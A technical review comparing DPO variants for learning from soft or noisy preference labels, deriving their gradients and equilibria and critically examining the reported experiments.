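In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) study how to choose the smoothing value when the dataset has only hard labels. They treat each label as a random draw from p, so the gradient from one label estimates the average gradient over all possible draws. Without smoothing, the estimate is correct on average but noisy. A smoothing value of 0.5 removes the noise because the label no longer has any effect, but it also removes the information about which response won.

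Their first theorem gives the best compromise for each of two aims. The smoothing value that minimises the squared error of the gradient is 2p(1 − p), or 0.42 at p = 0.7. The value that most often makes the gradient exactly right is the smaller of p and 1 − p, or 0.3 at the same p. Both formulas give 0 when the preference is certain and 0.5 when it is evenly split, so a doubtful pair should have more smoothing than a clear one.

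At p = 0.7, smoothing by 0.42 cuts the mean squared error of the gradient factor from 0.21 to about 0.034. The theorem shows how to make the best use of a hard label when p is known, but using p itself as a soft label would cut the error to zero. In practice, the theorem is useful as a guide when p is unknown, which Huang and colleagues say is usually the case because each prompt appears only once or a few times.

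Their method, Confidence Aware Label Smoothing (CALS), estimates confidence from the policy's own record of correct and incorrect predictions. During training it sorts pairs into bins by how far the policy's prediction σ(h) is from 0.5. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 share a bin, because they express the same confidence in opposite responses. For each bin k, the method counts how often the recorded winner differs from the response that the policy favours, and it updates the smoothing value to

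α_k = (α₀ · N_k + mistakes in the bin) / (N_k + pairs seen in the bin).

Here α₀ is an initial smoothing value, and N_k sets how strongly the estimate stays near it. With α₀ = 0.1 and N_k = 100, a bin with 60 mistakes in 200 pairs gets a value of 70 / 300, or about 0.23. The updates add almost no computation, since training already produces the predictions.

The gradient factor for a recorded winner becomes 1 − σ(h) − α_k, so updates are largest when the policy favours the wrong response in a bin where it is usually right. At the start of training, every prediction is close to 0.5 and the policy is right only about half the time. The smoothing value in the bins near 0.5 would drift towards 0.5, and the gradient factor would drop to zero before the policy had learned much. Huang and colleagues found that larger values of N_k helped in the bins nearer 0.5. They explain that many early pairs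 fall in those bins and would otherwise make their smoothing values change faster than the rest. The stronger prior probably also prevents training from stalling.

CALS does not use the judge's confidence, so if the policy makes the same prediction for two pairs, both get the same smoothing, even if the judge gave one 0.51 and the other 0.99. The estimate is most reliable in the first pass over the data, when the policy has not yet trained on the pairs it is predicting. In a second pass, memorised labels would make the policy look more accurate than it is.

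A second theorem describes where training would settle with unlimited data and smoothing values equal to the policy's true error rates. For p above 0.5, the policy's prediction would be

σ(h) = 1 − 2p + 2p².

At p = 0.7 the equilibrium probability is 0.58, a margin of about 0.32, or 3.2 nats at β = 0.1. At p = 0.9 it is 0.82. Huang and colleagues present this as a conservative equilibrium with more stable gradients, but the policy also understates every preference that is neither certain nor evenly split. At p = 0.7, sampled labels already include the 30% of cases in which y₂ wins, and the smoothing value counts that uncertainty again. The pairs stay in order of preference strength, but the policy's probabilities are no longer calibrated.

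The experiments test the two parts of the work separately. Huang and colleagues ran logistic regression on synthetic data, where they knew the true probabilities and used them to set the smoothing values. The rule based on the smaller of p and 1 − p had a lower average test loss than both the squared-error rule and training without smoothing, but the squared-error rule had the lowest variance. Huang and colleagues did not compare either rule with training on the known probabilities as targets, which would have been the most informative comparison for soft labels.

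CALS was tested by training two language models, Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B, on preference data from UltraFeedback and Orca. GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM both preferred responses from CALS to those from DPO with a constant smoothing value more often than the reverse. On Zephyr-7B, this held at settings of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which are presumably weights on the recorded winner, so 1.0 would be plain DPO. The initial value made little difference.

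These results favour an adaptive smoothing value over a constant one, although the size of the gain is hard to judge because the paper gives the win rates only as bar charts. Both evaluators were also closely related to the source of the training labels, since GPT-4 helped to label UltraFeedback and the ArmoRM score came from an output specific to that dataset. No run used the judge's own p̂ as the target, so the experiments don't show whether CALS is better or worse than a judge's soft labels.

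### Pairs with a soft label of 0.5

The main objection to conservative DPO is that it keeps updating on pairs that the judge scores as even. At p̂ = 0.5 the gradient factor is 0.5 − σ(h). This is zero at the start of training, when the margin h is zero, but training on other pairs changes the same parameters and moves h. If h grows to 2.2 on an even pair, the factor is −0.4, close in magnitude to the 0.5 with which plain DPO starts on a clear win, and the update pushes the margin back toward zero. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* calls such updates unnecessary because either response would be a good answer. It also reports that conservative DPO usually generated worse responses than plain DPO, despite predicting preferences more accurately.

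The paper describes these updates as forcing the two likelihoods to be balanced, which is true only relative to the reference model. At h = 0, the policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses. If y₁ is a hundred times more probable than y₂ under the reference model, it is also a hundred times more probable under the policy.

The pull towards zero is correct if the responses really have equal rewards, because equal rewards imply a margin of exactly zero in the RLHF solution from which DPO derives. Such pairs can also correct false generalisations. For example, if the policy has learned to favour length because the longer response won in most of the other pairs, a long and a short response of equal quality are evidence against that preference. A loss that skipped the pair would discard this evidence.

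But the reply fails if 0.5 means the judge has no information, for example because it can't look up which of two treaty dates is right. Conservative DPO would then undo a correct margin that the policy had learned elsewhere. Coarse scores can cause the same problem on a large scale, because each of the many ties Landesberg found in GPT-5's ratings would become a target margin of zero.

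## What if the labels are wrong rather than uncertain?

If the 0.7 in the running example comes from labelling errors, conservative DPO trains the policy to reproduce the error rate. Several methods instead try to recover the preference from before the errors.

### The random-flip model and robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each pair starts with a clean label, drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, and that an error then reverses the label with probability ε. The flip rate ε is below 0.5 and is the same for every pair, and whoever trains the policy knows its value. Under this model, the plain DPO loss mixes the loss for the clean label with the loss for its reverse. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the unwanted part:

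[(1 − ε) · L(observed) − ε · L(flipped)] / (1 − 2ε).

L(observed) is the plain DPO loss for the recorded label, and L(flipped) is the loss for the opposite label. Conservative DPO adds the same two terms. From here on, h is the margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser.

The proof that this loss is unbiased takes a few lines. With probability 1 − ε the label is intact, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(true) − εL(reversed). With probability ε an error has reversed the label, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(reversed) − εL(true). The average numerator is

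[(1 − ε)² − ε²] · L(true) + [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)] · L(reversed) = (1 − 2ε) · L(true).

Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L(true), so the average loss on noisy labels equals the plain DPO loss on clean ones.

Readers can disagree about a pair even when no label is wrong. Suppose 90% of readers prefer y₁ and errors flip 30% of the labels. Then y₁ wins in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of records. With many labels for the pair, plain DPO settles at σ(h) = 0.66. With ε = 0.3, robust DPO recovers 0.90, while conservative DPO settles at 0.56 because it smooths frequencies that the flips have already moved towards 0.5.

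The correction costs data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's parameters is at most of order

[1 / (1 − 2ε)] · √(d / n),

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of pairs. The first factor is 2.5 at ε = 0.3 and 5 at ε = 0.4. Robust DPO therefore needs about 6 or 25 times as many pairs as plain DPO needs with clean labels. The result assumes a log-linear policy (trainable weights on fixed features), a bound on the size of the weights, and training responses that cover the feature space well. For neural policies the bound has another term, which does not vanish as the data grows.

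### Experiments with robust DPO

In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews from IMDb, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs with a clear reward gap, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps on these noisy labels, robust DPO had a mean reward of 0.99, plain DPO 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Plain DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. In ordinary RLHF, applying the correction to the reward model raised the final policy's mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94, while smoothing raised it to 0.87.

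This is close to an ideal case for robust DPO. The errors match the loss's assumptions exactly, and the correct label for every pair favors positive sentiment, so errors on different pairs can cancel.

The second experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with no added errors. Since the flip rate was unknown, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and chose ε = 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. The table shows how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses.

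| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 22.20% | 45.78% |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.34% | 39.16% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.32% | 51.20% |

Robust DPO's advantage over plain DPO is modest. Conservative DPO used the hyperparameter value chosen for robust DPO, so tuning it separately might have improved its results. It is also unclear whether robust DPO gained by correcting errors or just by favoring every recorded winner more strongly.

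### Robust DPO with one label per pair

The gradient factor of robust DPO is

1 − σ(h) + ε / (1 − 2ε).

In the running example, if 0.7 is read as a flip rate of ε = 0.3, robust DPO adds 0.75 to the plain DPO factor. The resulting factor starts at 1.25 and never falls below 0.75. Plain DPO's factor shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, but robust DPO keeps widening the margin at a nearly constant rate. With one label, its loss on the pair falls without limit, so the margin has no finite optimum. Conservative DPO stops at h ≈ 0.85 on the same pair.

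Part of the difference is only scale, because leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε does not change which policy minimises the loss. Without the division, the factor starts at 0.5 for every ε, but it still levels off at ε instead of reaching zero.

The proof relies on errors cancelling across records. Among 100 similar pairs at h = 0, about 70 correct labels each push the margin up by 1.25 and 30 wrong ones push it down by 1.25, so the average push is 0.5, the same as with clean labels. The standard deviation of a single push is about 1.15, more than twice the average. If the policy can fit each pair separately, the errors don't cancel, and all 100 margins grow without limit in the recorded direction, including those of the 30 pairs with wrong labels.

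Setting a separate ε for each pair from the judge's confidence, such as 0.3 for a label of 0.7 and 0.01 for a label of 0.99, would let the pairs on which the judge is least informative dominate training. A pair's starting weight is 0.5 / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.51 for a label of 0.99, 1.25 for 0.7 and 25 for 0.51. The unbiasedness proof still works for a single pair if its ε is right, but the paper assumes one known flip rate, and its error bound does not cover separate rates.

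### What if the flip rate is misstated?

If the true flip rate is ε₀ and training uses ε, repeating the averaging above gives an expected loss of

[(1 − ε − ε₀) · L(true) + (ε₀ − ε) · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

In the next table, ε₀ is 0.3 and ε varies. The last two columns give the margin at which training would settle with many labels per pair, one for a unanimous preference and the other for a preference that 90% of readers share.

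| ε used in training | Weight on L(true) | Weight on L(reversed) | Margin, p = 1 | Margin, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.61 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0 | Infinite | 2.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.50 | −0.50 | Infinite | Infinite |

If ε is too low, some weight remains on the reversed loss, which gives conservative DPO with a little smoothing. If ε is too high, that weight becomes negative, and training pushes margins further than clean labels would. For p = 0.9, the correct margin is 2.20, but a finite margin exists only while ε is below 0.34, the share of records in which y₂ wins. Overestimating the flip rate by four percentage points is enough to leave no finite margin, so an underestimate is safer.

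### ROPO's noise-tolerant loss

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that robust DPO tolerates noise only if ε equals the true flip rate. Its method, robust preference optimization, uses a loss that doesn't require estimating that rate. The loss is a weighted sum of the plain DPO loss and σ(−h), with α times as much weight on σ(−h). The main experiments use α = 14.

The second term tolerates flips because σ(−h) and σ(h) add up to 1. With a flip rate of ε, its average is

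(1 − ε) · σ(−h) + ε · σ(h) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(−h).

For any ε below 0.5, the errors shrink the term and add a constant, but they do not move its minimum. By the same argument, the minimum for a preference of strength p is at σ(h) = 1 whenever p is above 0.5. The term tolerates noise because its target is the same for a 51% preference as for a 99% preference. Liang and colleagues keep a share of the DPO loss partly because it gives softer probabilities, which might protect minority preferences.

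The two losses also differ on pairs where the policy contradicts the label. As the margin falls from 0 to −2.2, plain DPO's gradient factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but ROPO's falls from 1.0 to 0.54. Partway through training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then generates new responses to the dropped prompts and adds pairs in which an original response beats a new one.

Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random in UltraFeedback and trained Mistral-7B. GPT-4 compared the trained models with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

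| Method | Win rate, no added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 90.60% | 86.21% | 82.67% |
| Conservative DPO | 76.27% | 63.60% | 58.88% |
| Robust DPO | 86.96% | 84.47% | 83.23% |
| ROPO, loss only | 89.19% | 87.58% | 86.34% |
| ROPO, loss and filtering | 89.44% | 88.20% | 88.07% |
| ROPO, complete | 91.06% | 88.63% | 87.70% |

Robust DPO beat plain DPO only when 40% of the labels were flipped, and then by less than a point. At the same flip rate, ROPO's loss alone added 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of ROPO.

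### Estimating errors pair by pair

Later methods try to identify which labels are wrong instead of assuming a single flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which gives each pair its own flip probability ε. A logistic regression predicts ε from the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy and implicit rewards. The policy then trains on −log [(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)], the exact loss that conservative DPO bounds from above. A pair has no effect at ε = 0.5, and above that the update favours the recorded loser. After a warm-up for the flip model, training alternates between the flip model and the policy. On HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with clearly better preferred responses, accuracy at 20% flips was 77% to 85% without the warm-up and 97% to 99% with it.

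Robust enhanced policy optimization (RE-PO), which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, introduced, estimates the reliability of each labeller instead. A labeller's reliability η is the probability that its label is correct. Bayes' rule combines η with the policy's own prediction, and for the DPO loss the probability that a given label is correct becomes

w = σ( h + log [η / (1 − η)] ).

RE-PO uses w as the soft label in the conservative DPO loss and moves η towards the average w of that labeller's pairs. When η = 0.7, w is 0.70 at a margin of 0, about 0.95 at a margin of 2.2 and about 0.21 at a margin of −2.2.

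FA-DPO and RE-PO have identical gradients if η = 1 − ε and RE-PO recalculates w at every step. They differ only in where the error rate comes from. The table compares the gradient factors on one recorded win, with ε = 0.3 where a method uses it and α = 14 for ROPO.

| Margin h | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO and RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
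| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Of the losses covered here, only conservative DPO stops pushing on a single label at a finite margin. FA-DPO and RE-PO give almost no weight to a label when the policy strongly favors the other response. RE-PO weakens the update for such labels but doesn't reverse it, contrary to Cao and colleagues' description, because w is always greater than σ(h) when η is above 0.5.

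Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on label flips generated by a logistic model of pair features. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Pythia-1B picked the better response in 70.8% of clean test pairs when trained with FA-DPO, 51.9% with plain DPO and 47.7% with robust DPO, which is below chance. FA-DPO's win rate was 69.8%, against 64.4% for plain DPO. The test favours FA-DPO because FA-DPO's flip model has the same form as the process that created the errors. With no added flips, FA-DPO still had higher accuracy than plain DPO, but its win rate was no better (66.9%, against 67.0% for plain DPO).

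Cao and colleagues report their main results as length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% on Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% on Llama-3-8B. The Mistral-7B gain depends on the initial value of η, the labeller's estimated reliability. Starting at 0.9 gave the 35.5% result, while starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave 30.9% to 31.4%. These runs treated all labels as coming from one labeller, so RE-PO learned a single flip rate. In a separate test with 227 human annotators, each with their own η, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points. The same approach could assign an η to each member of a panel of judges.

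*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds the possibility that neither response is clearly better. Its method, posterior label correction DPO, standardises each pair's implicit margin using a running mean and standard deviation, then converts the result into three weights. A high value favours treating the label as clean, a low value as flipped, and a value near zero as a tie. The clean weight multiplies the plain DPO loss, the flipped weight multiplies the loss for the opposite label, and the tie weight multiplies log(1 + exp(|h|)), which pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO and phases in the correction, mainly on pairs where one of the three weights dominates.

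The weights do not estimate error rates, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. Because the margins are standardised, a pair with a below-average margin looks suspicious even when the policy agrees with its label. The average flipped weight was already 0.27 with 5% of labels flipped, and it rose to 0.47 with 30% flipped. The weights are more useful for ranking pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, the average flipped weight was 0.47 on pairs whose labels had been flipped and 0.20 on the others.

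PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, as judged by a reward model. Most of the advantage came from UltraFeedback and HH Golden. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which are cleaner datasets, it averaged 50.6% and 50.2%, so the correction made little difference. With 30% of the labels in those two datasets flipped, it averaged 72.3% and 69.5% on three benchmarks. The second-best method, at 55.5%, is listed as "rDPO", but the paper's citation for it is to a length-regularised version of DPO, so the figure is weak evidence about robust DPO.

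The same comparison gives less favourable results for the earlier methods. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, slightly below plain DPO. ROPO averaged 59.6% on UltraFeedback but 34.6% on Nectar, which suggests that a method designed for noisy labels can substantially worsen results on clean ones. The studies used different starting models, datasets and evaluators, so this does not refute the original results, but the gains do not carry over to every setup.

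### When a judge's errors are systematic

Robust DPO treats errors as chance events that cancel across similar pairs. A judge that favours long answers or a certain style makes errors in one direction. Suppose the shorter response is better in a third of the pairs, but the judge picks the longer one in 60% of those. In the remaining pairs, the longer response is better and the judge always picks it. The overall error rate is 20%, so ε = 0.2 seems right.

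In the first group, however, the true flip rate is 0.6. If the policy treats the pairs in each group alike, the formula for a misstated flip rate puts a weight of 0.33 on the true label and 0.67 on its reverse. The policy then learns that the better, shorter response wins 33% of the time, compared with 40% under plain DPO. In the second group, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, which push the policy further towards the longer response. The correction therefore strengthens the length bias in both groups. RE-PO with one judge and a reliability of 0.8 has the same optimum as the correction in the first group.

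Position bias fits the random-flip model better. If the responses are ordered randomly, a bias toward the first position is as likely to favour the worse response as the better one. The errors are probably concentrated in pairs of similar quality, so the flip rate still varies. Judging each pair in both orders removes most of the bias before training.

FA-DPO lets the error rate vary with length, but its features are the same whichever response won. The flip model can therefore learn that labels are less reliable when the lengths differ greatly, but not that a win for the longer response is more suspect than a win for the shorter one, which is the pattern a length bias creates. Adding the signed length difference would allow this, but the model would then need a way to distinguish biased verdicts from cases where the longer answer is better.

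RE-PO and PLC-DPO use the policy's margin as evidence of whether a label is correct, but the policy learned that margin from the same labels. Length is an easy pattern to learn, so a judge that favours longer responses could soon pass that bias on to the policy. Suppose the policy then has a margin of 2.2 in favour of the longer response in every pair, and η is 0.9. RE-PO gives a label a 99% probability of being correct when the judge wrongly picks the longer response, but only 50% when the judge rightly picks the shorter one. ROPO's filter has a similar weakness, because it removes the labels to which the policy gives the lowest probability.

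Cho and colleagues recognise that the margin can be misleading when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors, but they offer some evidence that it is informative. On 8,000 clean held-out pairs, the flipped weight predicted disagreement between the dataset's label and a separate reward model with an AUROC of 0.78. But a reward model may share the judge's bias towards length or style, so agreement with human labels would be a stronger test.

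The label flips injected in these experiments are random, concentrated in difficult pairs, or dependent on features that don't reflect which response won. None of the experiments injects errors that consistently favour longer answers or a particular style. The methods also don't use the judge's confidence. RE-PO could easily do so by replacing η with the judge's probability for each pair, but if the judge were overconfident, its errors would then be harder to detect. A small human-labelled sample, split by which response is longer, would show whether the errors favour longer or shorter responses before anyone chooses a correction. Without such a sample, one option is a worst-case method, which trains against a range of possible errors instead of estimating one rate.

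## Should an uncertain pair count for less?

Training can also give a pair less weight when the judge is unsure about it. The recorded winner stays the same, but the pair changes the policy less than a clear one does. This suits pairs like the treaty-date example, where the judge doesn't know enough to decide, because the policy can learn mainly from pairs the judge is surer about.

Two methods use the weight 2p̂ − 1, which is 0 for an even pair, 0.4 at p̂ = 0.7 and 1 for a certain winner. Both take y₁ to be the response the judge favours, so p̂ is never below 0.5. Robust DPO with a flip rate of 1 − p̂ instead divides by 2p̂ − 1.

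### Geometric DPO

Plain DPO compares the policy's probability of the winner with its probability of the loser. Geometric DPO (GDPO), the method that *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* introduces, replaces each of these with a weighted geometric average of both:

winner: π(y₁ | x)^p̂ · π(y₂ | x)^(1 − p̂) / Z_w(x)

loser: π(y₁ | x)^(1 − p̂) · π(y₂ | x)^p̂ / Z_l(x)

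The two products equal the original probabilities at p̂ = 1 and are identical to each other at p̂ = 0.5, where neither response is favoured. The normalisers Z_w and Z_l are sums over many response pairs and are hard to estimate by sampling, so the paper treats them as constants and drops them. This is an approximation, because both sums change as the policy changes.

Without the normalisers, the log of the winner's average minus the log of the loser's average is

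(2p̂ − 1) · [log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x)].

The same replacement in the reference model produces the same multiplier. The implicit margin h therefore becomes (2p̂ − 1)h, and the loss is

−log σ((2p̂ − 1)h).

Its gradient factor is

(2p̂ − 1) · [1 − σ((2p̂ − 1)h)].

The first multiplier makes the updates smaller, and the second, inside the sigmoid, makes them fade more slowly as h grows. Since h is β times the log-ratio difference, geometric DPO is plain DPO with a separate coefficient, (2p̂ − 1)β, for each pair.

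### Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, put the multiplier outside the loss. Their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, works with any pairwise loss. The DPO version, CW-DPO, has the loss

−(2p̂ − 1) · log σ(h)

and the gradient factor (2p̂ − 1) · (1 − σ(h)). The judge is a small reward model, and p̂ is the sigmoid of the difference between its two scores.

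The weight does not have to be zero for ties. *GFRIEND* (2025) multiplies the DPO loss by log(1 + exp(α · |g⁺ − g⁻|)), where g⁺ and g⁻ are the preference levels of the two responses and α sets the sensitivity. A tie gets a weight of 0.69, and the weight has no upper limit. Afzali and colleagues tested a similar choice by using p̂ itself as the weight, so a tie kept half the weight of a pair judged with certainty. Their average score across three datasets fell from 72.7% to 69.4%.

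### What happens after the first step

At h = 0, conservative DPO has a gradient factor of p̂ − 0.5. Geometric DPO and CW-DPO have a factor of (2p̂ − 1) / 2, which is the same number. All three factors start at 0.2 on the running pair and differ only once h moves away from 0.

| Implicit margin h | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
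| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 4.60 | 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Conservative DPO stops at 0.85, but the weighted losses keep widening the margin without limit. A weight changes how quickly a pair moves the policy but sets no finite target. Above a margin of about 2, geometric DPO pushes harder on this doubtful pair than plain DPO at the same β.

An appendix to the geometric-averaging paper derives a tighter bound on the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy. The derivation assumes geometric DPO learns a reward gap equal to 2p̂ − 1 times the gap from plain DPO. This is reasonable early in training, when updates are proportional to 2p̂ − 1, but doubtful later, because updates on uncertain pairs fade more slowly, which lets their gaps catch up.

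Weights matter most when similar pairs have conflicting preferences. Suppose a policy can't distinguish among 100 similar pairs, each with one long and one short response. The judge favors the long response with confidence 0.95 in 60 pairs and the short one with confidence 0.55 in the other 40. If the judge is calibrated, people prefer the long response in 75% of comparisons, which is what conservative DPO would learn. Plain DPO would learn 60%, because it counts a 0.55 as a full win. CW-DPO would learn 93% and geometric DPO 97%. These weighted losses give clear cases more influence than plain DPO does, but they exaggerate the overall preference.

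They also skip every pair with a soft label of 0.5, which avoids conservative DPO's pull towards a zero margin but discards any useful evidence in those pairs.

### The geometric DPO experiments

In the geometric-averaging experiments, the researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, and used the larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. Labels on the original Reddit and Anthropic pairs were mostly near 0.5 or 1, so the researchers built new pairs from each dataset's preferred response and a response by PaLM 2-L. They also made a new dataset from Plasma Plan, a collection of everyday goals, such as seeing a film, with step-by-step plans. The new dataset has about 60,000 training pairs and 861 test examples. A "skewed" version drops the pairs with high soft labels, such as 0.8 and above, and keeps about 30,000. A "stairs" version has about 27,000 pairs, with more low-confidence labels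 than high-confidence ones.

The table gives the share of test prompts on which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's response to its own.

| Dataset | Before preference training | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, stairs | 47.7% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |
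| Anthropic Helpful | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Geometric DPO was best on every dataset, but it led plain DPO by only 1.5 to 2.7 points. On Plasma Plan, that lead amounts to 20 of the 861 prompts. Conservative DPO trailed by much more, especially on the skewed data, where most labels have modest confidence. In direct comparisons, the geometric versions of DPO, IPO and ROPO beat the corresponding baselines about 70% of the time. The ranking on Plasma Plan was the same with two open models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B. With Gemma-7B, geometric DPO won 82.6% of comparisons, plain DPO won 79.6% and conservative DPO won 74.3%.

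The choice of β affects how to read these results. In a sweep from 0.1 to 0.5 on Plasma Plan, plain DPO did best at 0.1 and geometric DPO at 0.3. According to the paper, a larger β restores the gradients from reliable pairs while leaving those from doubtful pairs small, which implicitly filters the data. But the first update is proportional to β times the gradient factor. For a pair with p̂ = 0.7, that product is 0.06 under geometric DPO at β = 0.3 and 0.05 under plain DPO at β = 0.1. Geometric DPO therefore gives the doubtful pair less weight only relative to clearer pairs, such as one with p̂ = 0.95, for which the product is 0.135.

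Giving uncertain pairs less weight does not protect the policy from confident mistakes. When the researchers reversed the soft labels of 30% of the Plasma Plan pairs, geometric DPO fell from 85.5% to 81.1%. Plain DPO, trained with 30% of its hard labels reversed, fell from 83.2% to 79.6%. Geometric DPO was still ahead but lost slightly more, because a label of 0.95 keeps its weight of 0.9 when it is reversed.

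The paper also tested online training, in which the policy generates new pairs as it learns. The feedback came either from a separate reward model or from the policy's own preference estimate, σ(h). Geometric DPO did best in both settings, with a marked gain under self-estimated preferences, while turning the estimates into hard labels hurt plain DPO. The self-estimate is a poor test of conservative DPO because, if p̂ = σ(h), the gradient factor p̂ − σ(h) is zero on every pair and the policy gets no update. Geometric DPO has a nonzero gradient once h has moved away from zero, but that gradient strengthens whatever the policy already prefers, whether or not the preference is correct.

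In the main experiments, PaLM 2-L wrote one response in each new pair, labelled the pairs, supplied reference answers and scored the results. The researchers also used it to pick the best of four late checkpoints for each run. A loss that makes better use of PaLM 2-L's labels should therefore score well even where its judgments differ from people's. On one set of Plasma Plan pairs, it agreed with human raters 81.3% of the time, which leaves considerable room for such differences. Each setting also had only one training seed, so the reported significance tests can't account for variation between runs.

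### Why did the best classifier write worse text?

A DPO-trained policy can classify preferences by choosing the response with the larger implicit reward. The geometric-averaging paper tested this on pairs of plans, with PaLM 2-L's labels as the correct answers. Plain, conservative and geometric DPO all did well when the pairs resembled the training data. Plain DPO's accuracy dropped from 94.0% to 61.6% on pairs that included a plan by GPT-4, and to 66.3% on pairs that included one by GPT-3.5. Geometric DPO's accuracy fell less. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy of the three, although it had generated the worst plans.

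The paper illustrates its explanation with a bandit problem, a simple task in which each answer is one of 100 actions and the reward rises steadily from the first action to the last. The training data has two peaks, around actions 20 and 70. Conservative DPO learned the preferences accurately, but its policy was still most likely to choose an action from the peak around 20, where rewards are lower. Plain and geometric DPO moved more probability to high-reward actions.

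Suppose, for example, that the reference model produces a weak answer three times as often as a better one, and the true reward gap is 0.85. At β = 1, the correct policy multiplies the better answer's odds by about 2.3, so the weak answer remains more probable, by 3 to 2.3. A loss that inflates the gap to 2.2 multiplies the odds by about 9, which makes the better answer more probable. The language model experiments used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so a modest improvement in the odds may not change the output.

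The example also suggests another remedy, a lower β. With the accurate gap and β = 0.5, the odds rise about 5.5 times, enough to put the better answer first. Conservative DPO may therefore have done worse because its policy stayed too close to the reference model. Outside the Reddit data, the experiments used β = 0.1 for conservative DPO, the same value as for plain DPO, and the β sweep covered only plain and geometric DPO. In conservative DPO, β sets the final distance from the reference model, so a lower value might have closed part of the performance gap.

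Conservative DPO also did better than plain DPO when the training data contained conflicting aims. After training on the Helpful and Harmless data together, it won 72.7% and 72.4% of comparisons on the two test sets, against 71.6% and 70.3% for plain DPO. Geometric DPO won 74.1% and 73.7%.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also reports a gap between classification and generation, in a comparison of two versions of a DPO method on Llama-3.2-3B. The version that classified held-out pairs more accurately (80.0% against 71.1%) had a lower win rate for its generated text (57.8% against 62.4%). On RewardBench, which also measures classification, the other version scored higher, 78.9 to 76.7. Classification accuracy on one test set is evidently a weak guide to text quality, but this result doesn't show that better classification causes worse writing.

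### Confidence from a weak model

Afzali and colleagues asked whether a very small judge could replace most human labels. They trained OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B as a reward model, usually on 30% of the human labels. This weak model then labelled the remaining pairs, which they used to train models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. Their main measure, gold reward accuracy, is the share of prompts on which an independent reward model scores the trained model's response above that of its supervised starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

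The table shows averages over four sizes of each model family on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. All three methods used the same prompts and responses. The middle row shows an earlier method that trains the weak model with DPO and uses its labels without weighting them.

| Labels for the larger model | OPT models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, plain DPO | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| Weak-model labels, plain DPO | 61.2% | 68.1% |
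| Weak-model labels, CW-DPO | 64.8% | 73.1% |

In another test, CW-DPO with 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, while plain DPO with all of them scored 69.7%. With 30% of the labels, CW-DPO beat plain DPO with the full set in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model. The exception was OPT-1.3B on the combined Helpful and Harmless data, where CW-DPO scored 69.9% and plain DPO scored 71.9%.

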